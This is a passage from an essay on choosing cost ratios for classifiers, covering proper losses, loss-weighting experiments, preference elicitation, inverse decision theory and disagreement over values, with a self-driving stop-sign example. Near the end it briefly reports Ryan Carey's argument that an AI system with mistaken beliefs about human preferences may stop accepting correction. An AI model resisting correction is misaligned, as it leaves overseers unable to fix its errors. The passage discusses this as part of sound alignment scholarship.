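That choice involves costs too. Schervish (1989), in *A General Method for Comparing Probability Assessors*, connected proper losses to simple decisions between two options. According to *Information, Divergence and Risk for Binary Experiments* (2009), he generalised a result that Shuford and colleagues had studied in 1966. Apart from some badly behaved exceptions, every proper loss for two classes is a weighted sum of the costs that people with different cost ratios would incur if they acted on the classifier's output.

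An imaginary fleet of cars illustrates how this works for log loss. The cars share one classifier, but each has its own threshold *t*, and together the thresholds cover every value between 0 and 1. In a car with threshold *t*, a missed stop sign costs 1 − *t* and a false stop costs *t*. The two costs always add up to 1, and *t* is the right threshold for their ratio. In a car with a threshold of 0.01, for example, a missed stop sign costs 99 times as much as a false stop.

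Now suppose the classifier outputs *q* for a real stop sign. Every car whose threshold *t* is above *q* drives on, at a cost of 1 − *t*. If each threshold gets the weight 1/[*t*(1 − *t*)], the fleet's total cost is the integral of 1/*t* from *q* to 1, which is −ln *q*, the log loss for a stop sign. For a postbox, the cars with thresholds up to *q* stop unnecessarily, and the same weighting gives a total cost of −ln(1 − *q*). *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this relation numerically in a simulated betting game, where the loss calculated directly and the weighted sum over thresholds both came to 0.0891 bits per round. *A User-Focused Approach to Evaluating Probabilistic and Categorical Forecasts* (2023) derives the Brier score in the same way, but with equal weight on every threshold.

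The two losses therefore distribute their weight over cost ratios very differently.

| Cost ratio *r* | Thresholds | Weight in log loss | Weight in Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 50% to 9.1% | 2.3 | 0.82 |
| 10 to 100 | 9.1% to 0.99% | 2.3 | 0.16 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 0.99% to 0.1% | 2.3 | 0.018 |

Log loss gives every tenfold range of ratios the same weight, while the Brier score gives very little to ratios above 100. For a stop sign, where many people would choose a high ratio, this is a reason to prefer log loss. But both losses give as much weight to ratios below 1, where a needless halt is worse than running a stop sign, as to ratios above 1.

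None of this would matter if a classifier learned every probability exactly. Real classifiers have limited data and capacity, and the loss function determines which errors training corrects first. Training "without costs" therefore still favours some cost ratios over others, much as Rudner's reply to the probability proposal would suggest. Philosophers have also used the theorem to say what makes a degree of belief accurate. Levinstein takes the practical losses a person might suffer by acting on a belief, averages them over the decisions that person might face, and shows that under natural assumptions the result is a proper loss.

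Assel and colleagues objected in 2017 that the Brier score averages over cost ratios no doctor would consider. In *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025), Flores, Schiff and colleagues respond with versions of the Brier score and log loss that cover only a plausible range of thresholds, such as 5% to 20%. People then have to agree on a range but not on a single ratio. Flores and colleagues intend these scores for judging finished classifiers. A restricted score would work poorly as a training loss, because a stop sign with an output of 0.1% would have the same loss as one with 4%, and nothing in the loss would push the lower output up. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) covers the reverse case, where the cost ratio is known but the share of patients with the disease varies.

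Researchers often train with a proper loss and then choose between models using a different measure. Flores and colleagues used a language model to classify the measures in 2,610 papers from three conferences in 2024. At two of the three, more than half the papers used accuracy. Fewer than 15% used the Brier score and fewer than 5% used log loss. A researcher who picks the most accurate model may discard the one whose probabilities are best for a cost ratio of 100.

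### Chest X-rays and a ratio of 99 to one

Weights in training also change the distribution over cost ratios. Multiplying the loss for each stop sign by *r* changes the weight on threshold *t* to *r*/[*t*(1 − *t*)(1 + (*r* − 1)*t*)]. With *r* at 99, decisions at a threshold of 1% count about 25 times as much, relative to decisions at 50%, as they do in ordinary training. Autor and colleagues found that this weighting made the results worse, even though it seems to be what someone with a cost ratio of 99 should want.

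They trained networks on chest X-rays and photographs. The X-rays were the 91,324 images in a public collection that had a single label, either one disease or "no finding". The photographs came from CIFAR-100 and its ten-class counterpart, CIFAR-10. They used a 121-layer network for the X-rays and a vision transformer for the photographs, both already trained on other images. In each experiment they picked one class, such as pneumonia or cats, and assumed that it mattered 99 times as much as any other.

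Autor and colleagues made the comparison that Ho and Wookey left out of their experiment with handwritten digits. They trained one group of networks with the weight of 99 in the loss function and the other with ordinary cross-entropy, then adjusted the second group's outputs for the same weight. They scored both groups on new images by the weighted loss, which the first group had been trained to reduce. They also measured "classification utility", which counts correct answers and gives more credit for those in the important class. The table shows averages over five training runs of each version.

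| Class with the higher weight | Weighted loss, costs in training | Weighted loss, costs applied afterwards | Reduction in loss | Gain in utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 7.0% | 5.8% |
| Cardiomegaly (enlarged heart) | 0.401 | 0.383 | 4.5% | 0% |
| Infiltration (a shadow on the lung) | 0.214 | 0.211 | 1.4% | 0% |
| Pneumothorax (collapsed lung) | 0.370 | 0.347 | 6.2% | 2.3% |
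| Cat (CIFAR-10) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 27.3% | 0.1% |
| Maple tree (CIFAR-100) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 15.4% | 0.9% |

Applying the costs afterwards gave a lower average loss every time. For every disease except infiltration, even the worst of the five runs with this method beat the best run with weighted training. In a further experiment, which weighted each disease by its rarity, the reduction was 3.7%. The researchers recorded the best result each network reached on the test images at any point in training, which makes both methods look better than they are. For pneumonia, however, applying the costs afterwards did better after every pass through the data.

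The effect on decisions was much smaller than the effect on the loss. The 27% reduction for cats corresponds to a rise in utility from 0.988 to 0.989, and for two of the diseases utility was the same to three decimal places. The choice of method changed the decisions substantially only for pneumonia.

Autor and colleagues explain the result by distinguishing between choosing and learning. A weight of 99 leads the network to make the right choices given its current ability to tell cases apart, but it also reduces what they call the incentive to learn, meaning how much the loss falls when that ability improves. Suppose half the patients in a group have pneumonia, and a better network could split them into two equal groups, one with an 80% chance of pneumonia and the other with a 20% chance. With ordinary cross-entropy, learning this split lowers the average loss by 28%. With the weight of 99,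 it lowers the loss by only 15%, because the best outputs for the two halves are 99.7% and 96.1%, both close to the 99% that is best for the undivided group.

This explanation is incomplete, because a doctor with a cost ratio of 99 acts on any chance above 1% and would treat both halves of the group without needing to tell them apart. A weaker incentive to learn the split can only harm her decisions by changing the path that training takes, for instance if the features that separate 20% from 80% also help with the difficult cases near 1%. Autor and colleagues describe the problem as a distortion of the surface that training moves across, but they don't test which features the networks learned. They also note that weighting strengthens the incentive at extreme probabilities, so it could conceivably help on tasks where the early stages of learning are very easy.

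The weights may also have made the networks rely on too few images. Pneumonia appeared in about 0.3% of the training X-rays, or roughly 200 images, and with a weight of 99 these made up nearly a quarter of the total weight. In CIFAR-10, cats made up 92% of the total weight. Estimates that depend so heavily on part of the data tend to be less precise. Autor and colleagues consider a related statistical explanation and object that, if it were right, ordinary training would give better results even without the later adjustment, whereas the unadjusted outputs did worse. But unadjusted outputs don't reflect the costs, so their poor score is little evidence of how precisely each network had estimated the probabilities.

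The experiments also used more than two classes. Three of the same researchers had earlier studied pneumonia alone and found a statistically significant but small effect, and Autor and colleagues suspect that the harm grows as the task becomes more complex. They also cite a 2022 comparison by Vanderschueren and colleagues, who concluded that using the costs in the decision matters more than whether they are applied during training or afterwards. For a car that only has to tell stop signs from postboxes, the evidence therefore mildly favors applying costs later.

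### Weights that wear off

Earlier experiments raised a different doubt, about whether weights have any lasting effect on a large network. Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, using 5,000 photographs of each and 17 different weightings from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights changed how many of the test images the networks labelled as dogs. After 1,000 passes through the data, the effect had disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images, about as often as networks that differed only in their random starting point (78%).

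Loss weights matter when a classifier has to accept one mistake to avoid another. A large network can often fit every training image, so it doesn't face that choice. If it gives a stop sign in the training set a 99.99% chance of being a stop sign, the loss on that image is about 0.0001, and multiplying it by 10 raises it only to about 0.001. Byrd and Lipton started from theoretical work on simpler networks, which had shown that continued training moves the boundary between two separable classes to the position furthest from the nearest examples on both sides. That position doesn't depend on the loss weights.

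The weights kept some of their effect when Byrd and Lipton penalised large parameters (L2 regularisation) or used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals between layers. They found this unsatisfactory, because the effective cost ratio then depends on a technical setting that has nothing to do with costs. Removing examples of one class did have a lasting effect. Stopping early, as many engineers do, also preserved the influence of the weights. In a test with the language model BERT, the results took more than 100 passes through the data to settle, but BERT is usually trained for three or four.

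Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, later explained mathematically why the effect of weighting fades when a network can separate the training data. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024) reports that weights can still influence how well a network performs on new data when training stops after a finite number of steps. This fits the X-ray results, where the networks used batch normalisation and did best within the first ten passes, while the weights still had a harmful effect.

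Byrd and Lipton also cite earlier evidence of a problem with relying on a network's probabilities. Once the network fits its training data perfectly, its log loss on new data can rise while its accuracy is still improving, because it gets more answers right but becomes far too confident in the wrong ones. An engineer who plans to apply a cost ratio later needs to stop training earlier than one who cares only about accuracy, or recalibrate the outputs. If the ratio is high, the probabilities must be accurate at very low thresholds.

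### Costs from a tree of categories

Even with hundreds of classes, applying costs after training requires only a cost matrix and a little arithmetic. In *No Cost Likelihood Manipulation at Test Time for Making Better Mistakes*, Karthik, Prabhu and colleagues (2021) took an ordinary network and chose the class with the lowest expected cost, using distances in a tree of categories as the costs. They compared this method with several that build the tree into training.

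Those methods lowered the average severity of mistakes, but the two examined in detail did so mostly by adding mild mistakes while leaving the severe ones in place. If a classifier makes 100 mistakes with an average severity of 5, and then 50 more with a severity of 1, the average falls to about 3.7 even though nothing has improved. The probabilities from these methods were also poorly calibrated. The ordinary network with costs applied after training lost very little accuracy, and the alternatives in its lists of most likely classes were much closer to the right answer.

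Its first choice changed less often. Suppose a network gives "rose" a 40% chance, "bus" 35% and "car" 25%, and that confusing a flower with a vehicle costs 2 while confusing two vehicles costs 1. The expected cost is 1.2 for "rose" and 1.05 for "bus", so the system should answer "bus". But Karthik and colleagues prove that any class with a probability above 50% has the lowest expected cost, whatever the shape of the tree. Modern networks are often that confident, so applying the costs often doesn't change the first choice.

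The proof doesn't apply when confusing two classes costs more in one direction than in the other. With a cost ratio of 100, the car should stop for the object behind the hedge, even though it is 98% likely to be a postbox. Karthik and colleagues' method would work equally well with such costs.

### The ratio still has to come from someone

All these experiments take the costs as given, so their results concern how to use a ratio once someone has it. Autor and colleagues assumed a ratio of 99, Byrd and Lipton tried powers of two, and Karthik and colleagues took the costs from a tree.

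Postponing the choice helps most when the person who acts knows more about the consequences than the person who trains the model. Jeffrey's doctor, for example, knows that her patient is a child. But a driver approaching a junction can't stop to enter a cost ratio, so the carmaker has to choose a threshold before the car leaves the factory. It then faces the same question as the engineer who wanted a number before training, which is how much worse one mistake is than the other. Jeffrey did not try to answer that question. He thought it even harder to justify putting numbers on the value of outcomes than putting probabilities on hypotheses.

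## The view that costs should be learned from people

In 2015, Google Photos labelled Black people as gorillas. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, uses this error to argue that engineers should stop giving classifiers a fixed set of costs. Equal costs penalize calling a person a gorilla no more than mistaking one breed of dog for another. Hardly anyone would defend those costs, but an engineer filling in a cost matrix for a thousand labels might not think of that particular mistake. Russell proposes that the system be uncertain about the costs, ask people which mistakes are worse, and sometimes decline to classify a picture.

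Russell argues in *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* that people can seldom specify an objective completely and correctly. He proposes a machine that aims only to satisfy human preferences, starts out uncertain about what they are, and learns about them from human behaviour. In *If We Succeed* (2022), he counts requests, commands and even inaction as behaviour. For a classifier, the unknown preferences are the entries in the cost matrix. Russell's machine would have to learn the doctor's costs rather than report a probability and leave the costs to the doctor, as Jeffrey's scientist could.

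### What an answer is worth

Suppose an engineer thinks the cost ratio *r* is either 10 or 1,000, with equal probability. If she can't learn anything more, she can use the average, 505, as if it were the true ratio. Russell accepts this, but points out that averaging is no longer valid when more evidence about people's preferences could become available.

The object behind the hedge, with its 2% chance of being a stop sign, shows why. At a ratio of 505, driving on has an expected cost of 10.1 false stops and stopping has an expected cost of 0.98, so the car stops. If the engineer can first ask someone who knows the ratio, the car drives on at an expected cost of 0.2 when the answer is 10, and stops at 0.98 when it is 1,000. The average is 0.59, so asking lowers the expected cost by 0.39 false stops per object like this. For an object with a 60% chance of being a stop sign, asking doesn't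 lower the expected cost, because the car stops at either ratio. A system can therefore ask only about the mistakes where an answer would change what it does, which is the only realistic way to deal with a million kinds of mistake.

The average also depends on the unit. If the engineer measures costs in missed stop signs, a false stop costs either 1/10 or 1/1,000 of a missed sign, which averages about 0.05 and implies a ratio of about 20. The car should then drive past the object it would otherwise have stopped for. The unit doesn't matter when the ratio is known, but when the ratio is uncertain, choosing a unit means assuming that the harm of one mistake is fixed and only the other's is in doubt. An engineer who can learn the ratio doesn't have to make that assumption.

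Declining to classify is easy for a photo service, since the user just sees a picture without a label, but a car has to do something. Russell says in *Human Compatible* (2019) that handing control to a person when the car is confused "simply doesn't work", because people quickly stop paying attention to the road and can't take over in time. The car can still slow down and look again, but that has a cost too, and the system needs to know the ratio of the costs to decide when to do it.

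### Searching for the ratio with comparisons

People are often inaccurate when they put an absolute value on something, so Hiranandani, Boodaghians and colleagues (2018), in *Performance Metric Elicitation from Pairwise Classifier Comparisons*, ask them only to compare. In their method, metric elicitation, a person sees the results of two classifiers and says which she prefers. For the car, the two classifiers might have the following results on the same set of objects.

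| | Missed stop signs | False stops |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier A | 10 | 500 |
| Classifier B | 5 | 1,000 |

Classifier B misses five fewer stop signs than classifier A but makes 500 more false stops. Someone who prefers B therefore thinks a missed stop sign is more than 100 times as bad as a false stop, and someone who prefers A thinks it is less than that, though neither has to name a number.

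The engineers can train one classifier that estimates probabilities, then move its decision threshold to get a different classifier for each question. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022) explains that each cost ratio has its own best threshold, so finding the threshold a person likes best is equivalent to finding her ratio. Hiranandani and colleagues show that her satisfaction rises steadily up to that threshold and falls steadily after it, so each comparison can rule out some of the remaining thresholds.

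Suppose we know only that *r* lies between 1 and 1,000,000. A sensible first question is whether *r* is above 1,000, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale. The table gives the example of someone whose ratio is 50 and who answers every question correctly.

| Question | Is *r* above this number? | Answer | Remaining range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | No | 1 to 1,000 |
| 2 | 32 | Yes | 32 to 1,000 |
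| 3 | 178 | No | 32 to 178 |
| 4 | 75 | No | 32 to 75 |
| 5 | 49 | Yes | 49 to 75 |
| 6 | 60 | No | 49 to 60 |
| 7 | 54 | No | 49 to 54 |

The range starts at six powers of ten, and each answer halves it on the logarithmic scale. After seven answers it covers 6/128 of a power of ten, so its top is about 1.11 times its bottom. The decision threshold is then between about 1.8% and 2.0%, which is precise enough for almost any purpose. In general, Hiranandani and colleagues prove that the number of comparisons grows only with the logarithm of the precision required, and that no method can do fundamentally better.

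Their own algorithm is more cautious and uses four questions each time it halves the range. It picks five evenly spaced points in the current range, and the person compares each adjacent pair. Her preferences should rise towards one of the points and fall after it. If her answers don't fit this pattern, the algorithm moves in a default direction.

The algorithm also searches over an angle, which runs from 0 to 90 degrees. The ratio is the angle's cotangent, so a ratio of 1 is at 45 degrees and every ratio above 100 falls within the first 0.6 of a degree. In one test, Hiranandani and colleagues stopped the search once the range was narrower than 0.02 radians, or about 1.1 degrees, which takes seven halvings and 28 comparisons. For someone with a very high ratio, the final range would include every ratio above about 81, so a carmaker would do better to search on a logarithmic scale.

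In that test, the algorithm recovered the weights on the two kinds of mistake to within 0.01. But the highest ratio between the weights was only about 5.7, and the answers came from a computer programmed with the true ratio. User studies are needed to show how consistently real people answer.

### What one wrong answer does

Suppose the person with a ratio of 50 misreads the first question and says that *r* is above 1,000, so the search continues between 1,000 and 1,000,000. She answers the remaining six questions correctly, saying "no" each time, and the final range is 1,000 to 1,114. The result is about 20 times too high, and the car will stop for any object with at least a 0.1% chance of being a stop sign, when the threshold should be 2%. Her later answers can't correct the mistake because the search never returns to the half it ruled out.

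A wrong answer to the last question would do almost no damage, since it would give a range of 54 to 60. The second question is early too, but a wrong answer to it would only give a range of 28 to 32. The damage depends on the distance between the true ratio and the number in the question, and early questions are risky because that distance can be very large.

Hiranandani and colleagues prove that their method tolerates some wrong answers, but they assume that people give them only when they value the two classifiers almost equally. Someone with a ratio of 50 might then answer the fifth question wrongly, since it asks about 49, but not the first. The guarantee doesn't cover a person who misreads the table or presses the wrong button.

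Asking each question several times helps with such slips. If each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong, the chance that all seven are right is only 48%. Asking each question three times and taking the majority answer raises this to 82% but requires 21 questions. A system could also go back to the first question after a run of identical answers, since a correct search seldom ends at the edge of a range. Neither remedy works if the person misunderstands the question in the same way every time.

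Companies can also get such comparisons from large groups. *Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and its Applications* (2022) notes that comparing two classifiers is already common in industry. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions of a product to different users and sees which gets the better response. A photo service can learn about its labels this way, but a carmaker can't let cars miss stop signs to measure how people react. It has to describe the outcomes instead, and people may judge a described outcome differently from one they have experienced. Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, give this as one reason to learn from decisions that people make anyway.

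### Inferring the ratio from decisions

Laidlaw and Russell study inverse decision theory, which starts from someone's decisions and works back to the costs that would explain them. Davies, Swartz and colleagues introduced it in the mid-2000s to study how doctors choose treatments.

Suppose a driver stops for an object that has a 2% chance of being a stop sign, and later drives past one with a 0.5% chance. If she minimises expected cost, her threshold *t* for stopping is at most 2% and above 0.5%. Since *t* = 1/(1 + *r*), where *r* is the cost of missing a stop sign divided by the cost of stopping needlessly, *r* = (1 − *t*)/*t*. Her ratio is therefore between 0.98/0.02, or 49, and 0.995/0.005, or 199. If she also stops for an object with a 1% chance, the lower limit rises to 99.

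We can't learn a driver's ratio from objects she identifies with certainty, because a driver with a ratio of 2 and a driver with a ratio of 2,000 both stop for an obvious stop sign and drive past an obvious postbox. Laidlaw and Russell give the example of quarantine during an outbreak. Nobody would quarantine a traveller with a perfectly accurate negative test, but people might disagree about one who has some symptoms and no test result, and their decisions would show how they weigh freedom against public health. If there is never any uncertainty, no method can determine the ratio from any number of decisions. This surprised Laidlaw and Russell, who note that earlier researchers had expected uncertainty to make preferences harder to learn.

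They also calculate how many decisions are enough. To find the threshold to within *ε*, with a chance of failure of at most *δ*, it suffices to observe

*m* ≥ ln(2/*δ*)/(*p*꜀ × *ε*)

decisions, where *p*꜀ measures how common cases near the threshold are. More exactly, at least a share *p*꜀ × *ε* of all cases must lie within *ε* above the threshold, and the same share within *ε* below it. The proof rests on the fact that one case from each side is enough. If the driver stops for an object just above her threshold and drives past one just below it, the threshold must lie between the two. The formula gives the number of decisions needed to make it unlikely that either case is missing.

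Suppose the driver's true threshold is 1%, and we want to find it to within half a percentage point, with 95% confidence. If one object in 1,000 falls within half a point above the threshold and one in 1,000 within half a point below, the formula gives ln(40)/0.001, or about 3,700 decisions. If such borderline objects are ten times as common, about 370 decisions are enough. The researchers prove that no method can improve on the formula by more than a constant factor.

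Knowing the threshold to within half a percentage point still leaves the cost ratio very uncertain, since thresholds of 0.5% and 1.5% correspond to ratios of 199 and about 66. To find a ratio near 99 to within about 10%, we would need the threshold to within a tenth of a point, which takes five times as many decisions, or about 18,000, if objects are spread evenly around the threshold. For a ratio near 1,000, the threshold is only 0.1%, so we would need even more decisions. An observer has to watch twice as many decisions to halve the error, whereas metric elicitation takes only one more halving of the range, because an interviewer can choose the most informative question while an observer has to wait for an informative object to turn up.

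The same approach can test whether someone applies one ratio to everyone. Laidlaw and Russell suggest dividing an emergency doctor's decisions about suspected heart attacks by whether the patient has insurance, then estimating a threshold for each group. A higher threshold for uninsured patients would suggest that the doctor considers a missed heart attack less serious, relative to a needless treatment, when the patient has no insurance.

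### Beliefs and costs explain the same behaviour

This reasoning depends on knowing what the decision maker believed. Laidlaw and Russell generally assume that both the driver and the researcher know the true probability that an object is a stop sign. But suppose the driver thought that the object with a 2% chance had a 20% chance. Her decision to stop then shows only that her threshold is at most 20%, so *r* is at least 0.8/0.2, or 4. She may greatly fear missing stop signs, or she may have an ordinary level of concern and overestimate how common they are.

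Watching her for longer may not settle the matter. A driver with accurate beliefs stops when the odds of a stop sign, multiplied by *r*, are at least 1. If she overstates the odds by a factor of *k*, she stops when the true odds, multiplied by *k* × *r*, are at least 1, so an observer can infer only the product of *k* and *r* from her behaviour. In this example, she mistakes a probability of 2% (odds of 1 to 49) for 20% (odds of 1 to 4), which makes *k* 12.25. If she overstates all odds by that factor and has a ratio of 4, she will stop for the same objects as a driver with accurate beliefs and a ratio of 49. If an observer assumed her beliefs were accurate and inferred a ratio between 49 and 199, her real ratio would be between 4 and about 16.

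The difference matters when a car uses the ratio. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, a ratio of 49 will make the car stop for objects that the driver herself would pass if she knew the odds. The doctor, too, may care equally about all her patients and have two thresholds only because she wrongly believes that the same symptoms are less likely to mean a heart attack in those without insurance.

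Russell illustrates the problem with chess. A player who loses has made a mistake somewhere, but a machine that assumed perfect rationality might infer from the losing move that the player wanted to lose. Laidlaw and Russell cite a 2018 paper by Armstrong and Mindermann for the general problem that poor decisions in pursuit of one set of preferences can look the same as good decisions in pursuit of another.

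### Ways around the problem

One remedy is to tell people the probabilities. The comparison between classifiers A and B lists how many mistakes of each kind occur, so a person's belief about how common stop signs are doesn't affect the answer. Beliefs and costs are therefore hard to separate mainly when researchers observe behavior, whereas the gap between described and experienced outcomes mainly affects answers to questions. A researcher observing a driver could also ask her, each time she stopped, how likely she thought a stop sign was. This replaces a hard question about costs with one about probabilities, and people can at least check their answers against what the object turns out to be.

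Laidlaw and Russell offer a way to allow for some mistakes without asking the decision maker anything. Suppose an emergency doctor has time to check only blood pressure and heart rate. A patient might have a 30% chance of a heart attack given the full medical record, but only a 5% chance given those two measurements. If the doctor sends the patient home, a researcher who used the full record would conclude that her threshold is above 30%, but one who knew what she had looked at would conclude only that it is above 5%. The formula for the number of decisions stays the same here, with the probabilities based on the evidence she used.

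If the researcher doesn't know what the doctor looked at, he may still be able to infer both her evidence and her ratio from her decisions. This requires a further technical condition, and the number of decisions needed can grow with the square of the precision, so halving the error can take about four times as many. The method can also allow for a doctor who gives some symptoms too much weight and others too little.

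In all these versions, the doctor still picks the best threshold for the evidence she uses, given how often heart attacks really occur. The versions therefore exclude the driver who overstates all the odds by a factor of 12. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not minimise expected cost at all, and leave alternatives such as prospect theory to later work. In prospect theory, people typically give small probabilities too much weight. This kind of error would make a driver's ratio look higher than it is.

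Russell answers more generally that machines must take account of how people actually think. Rohin Shah, who reviewed *Human Compatible* for the *Alignment Newsletter*, agrees with much of the book but thinks it is extremely hard to build a completely accurate model of how behaviour reflects preferences. He thinks the model may not need to be completely accurate, because a system that remains uncertain will let people correct it, but he doubts whether that is enough.

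He also discusses two criticisms of relying on uncertainty. Ryan Carey showed that a system with a mistaken belief about what people want may no longer accept correction. Eliezer Yudkowsky pointed out that a system eventually runs out of things to learn, and then acts as if its average estimate were a known objective. According to Shah, Russell's response is that a system should never assign any possibility zero probability. For the car, an engineer should not rule out ratios above 1,000 at the start, since the system could then never learn that the ratio is 5,000.

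Keeping every possibility open doesn't separate beliefs from costs, though. If a ratio of 4 with exaggerated odds and a ratio of 49 with accurate odds predict exactly the same decisions, observing those decisions can't change the relative probability of the two explanations. A system that initially assigned them equal probability would still do so after a million observations. To tell them apart, it needs other evidence, such as the driver's answers to questions about what she expected to see.

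Even a perfect estimate of the driver's ratio would reflect only what matters to her. When she drives past a half-hidden sign, she saves her own time and puts other people at risk, so her ratio depends partly on how much she cares about them. Russell lists how a machine should weigh the interests of several people as an open problem for his proposal. With Google Photos, the company's engineers might be the ones answering questions about costs, although the harm fell on the people in the pictures.

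## The view that there is no single correct ratio

Suppose a carmaker asks a passenger, a pedestrian and the driver of the car behind how many times worse it is to miss a stop sign than to stop for one that isn't there, and they answer 50, 500 and 20. Anyone who wants to learn the ratio from people has to pick one of these answers or combine them. But there may be no correct ratio. Safety and saved time may not be measurable on the same scale, the two mistakes harm different people, and some people refuse to trade a life against a delay at all.

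### Hard choices

The Oxford philosopher Ruth Chang, in *Human in the Loop!*, describes a choice as hard when each option is better in some respects, but neither is better overall and they aren't equally good. One of her examples is whether to become a physician or an architect. She calls such options "on a par" and says that people can still compare them.

Philosophers often test whether someone considers two options exactly equal by changing one of them slightly. Suppose an official can't say which is worse, one missed stop sign or 100 false stops. If she considered them equally bad, she would judge 101 false stops to be worse than the missed stop sign. But she may find that comparison just as hard, in which case her ratio isn't exactly 100. The same may be true of every number between 20 and 500.

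An official who has an exact ratio but doesn't know what it is would behave the same way. Chang separates the two cases by asking whether the options themselves make it acceptable to flip a coin. She thinks they do when someone is merely uncertain, but not when the options are on a par. This test is hard to apply to the car. People would object if a carmaker flipped a coin to choose between ratios of 50 and 500, but their objection might be that it should have investigated further, which would be a complaint about uncertainty.

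According to *The Parity Model*, an article by Oxford's Faculty of Law, Chang thinks most AI systems are built on the false assumption that one option must be better than, worse than or equal to another. A cost matrix relies on this assumption because it gives every mistake a number. Her team is developing systems that flag hard choices, such as a choice between two job candidates with different strengths. The hiring committee would decide what matters most, and its decision would help shape the algorithm from then on. So far this is a one-year project with simplified "toy" models.

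Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, argues that involving a person is not enough in many settings, and that systems designed to optimise several objectives at once can't identify options that lack a common measure. A hiring committee can take a week to decide, but a car has a second or two, so people would have to settle the hard choice before the carmaker sells it, and they would still end up with a number. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2019), in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, cite Chang's idea that people can create a new reason for an option by standing behind it. On that view, the carmaker commits to a ratio rather than discovering it, and a competitor could commit to a different one without making an error.

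### Passengers, pedestrians and the driver behind

Even if everyone has an exact ratio, the two mistakes harm different people. A pedestrian at the junction may die if the car misses the sign, but she loses nothing if it stops for a postbox. The driver behind may hit the car if it brakes for no reason. If they cared only about themselves, her ratio would be infinite and his would be close to zero, so their answers of 500 and 20 reflect some concern for others.

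*Fairness On The Ground* (Bakalar, Barreto and colleagues, 2021), a paper by a team at Facebook, describes the same conflict in spam filtering. Publishers suffer most when a filter removes a legitimate post, and readers suffer when it lets spam through. The researchers see no single right answer and want the company to choose a ratio deliberately. If the company decides that removing a legitimate post is ten times as bad as showing spam, the filter should remove a post only when the probability of spam is at least 91%.

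Dobbe and colleagues discuss a public dispute over a confidence threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face recognition system to compare members of Congress with arrest photos, and reported several false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set a lower threshold than the company recommended for such a high-risk use. But Amazon and its customers had decided how the system should work, and the people it might wrongly match had no say. Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to give those affected ways to object during design, training and use.

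Merging the answers doesn't avoid the conflict, because different methods give different results.

| Method of merging 20, 50 and 500 | Ratio | Threshold | Object with a 2% chance of being a stop sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average, with costs in false stops | 190 | 0.5% | Stop |
| Geometric mean (cube root of the product) | 79 | 1.2% | Stop |
| Median | 50 | 1.96% | Stop |
| Average, with costs in missed stop signs | 42 | 2.3% | Drive on |

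Eckersley argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that some conflicts have no satisfactory compromise. His main evidence comes from population ethics, which compares outcomes with different numbers of people. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius proved that any complete ranking of populations leads to at least one of six unwelcome conclusions. One is that a very happy population is worse than some much larger population whose lives are barely worth living. The principles that would rule out all six contradict each other, because together they rank outcomes in a circle. Eckersley expects similar contradictions wherever people have several goals that they can't reduce to one another. He adds that learning the goals from people doesn't help if the system must still rank every outcome.

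These theorems have little direct bearing on a car, which doesn't decide how many people will exist. Eckersley also mentions Arrow's theorem, which shows that no voting system can combine people's rankings while meeting a few reasonable conditions, but he says its assumptions may not apply to AI. In any case, a majority vote can settle a single ratio if each person likes a ratio less the further it is from her own, because the median of people's preferred ratios then beats every other number. When people have to set several ratios at once, for example for stop signs, traffic lights and crossings, every option can lose to some other option. Someone must also decide who votes, and if the carmaker asks only its customers, the pedestrian's ratio of 500 won't count.

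### Refusing the trade

In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (2000), Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues studied people who reject such comparisons altogether. They call a value sacred if a community treats it as infinitely important, which makes it taboo to weigh it against money or convenience. In one experiment, 228 people read about a hospital director who, in some versions, could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old boy or on the hospital's other needs. The researchers measured the readers' outrage on a scale from 1 to 7.

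| Director's decision | Average outrage |
|---|---|
| Quickly saves the boy | 1.51 |
| Saves the boy after long thought | 3.43 |
| Spends the money on other needs after long thought | 5.71 |

In other versions, the director had one liver and two dying boys, and thinking for a long time reduced the outrage from 4.37 to 3.18.

An engineer who spends weeks working out how many delays are as bad as one death might expect people to react as they did to the director who hesitated over money. This may help explain why people avoid naming a ratio, but it doesn't show that the ratio is infinite. Tetlock and colleagues note that people's choices may contradict what they say about sacred values. People also disagree about what is taboo. In another experiment, markets in votes and body organs outraged liberals, conservatives and socialists but hardly annoyed libertarian students.

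Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, adds that people often accept a taboo trade when someone presents it as routine or as a tragic choice. A carmaker could honestly present the stop sign as a tragic choice, because a needless stop can injure the driver behind. The ratio therefore compares injuries with other injuries as well as with lost seconds.

The refusal, taken literally, also makes the car useless. If missing a stop sign is infinitely costly, driving on has an infinite expected cost whenever the probability of a stop sign is above zero, so the threshold *t* is zero. A neural network almost never assigns a class a probability of exactly zero, so the car would almost never move. If a death caused by a false stop is infinitely costly too, both actions have an infinite expected cost and the rule doesn't determine which to take.

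The same problem arises with a wild mushroom that a classifier considers 20% likely to be deadly. If death has an infinite cost, eating the mushroom has an infinite expected cost, while throwing it away means losing only a good dinner. Most people would also throw it away, but the same calculation would rule out a mushroom with a one-in-a-billion risk, and so almost any meal. A finite cost is enough to reject this mushroom, since at 20% a death only has to be more than four times as bad as a lost dinner. FungiTastic's *Cost-sensitive Classification*, a benchmark for programs that identify fungi, heavily penalizes calling a poisonous species edible and lets users set their own costs.

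Someone who refuses the trade could let the car ignore tiny risks, for example by driving on when the chance of a stop sign is below one in a million. The car would then move, but it would make the same decisions as it would with a ratio of 999,999 to 1.

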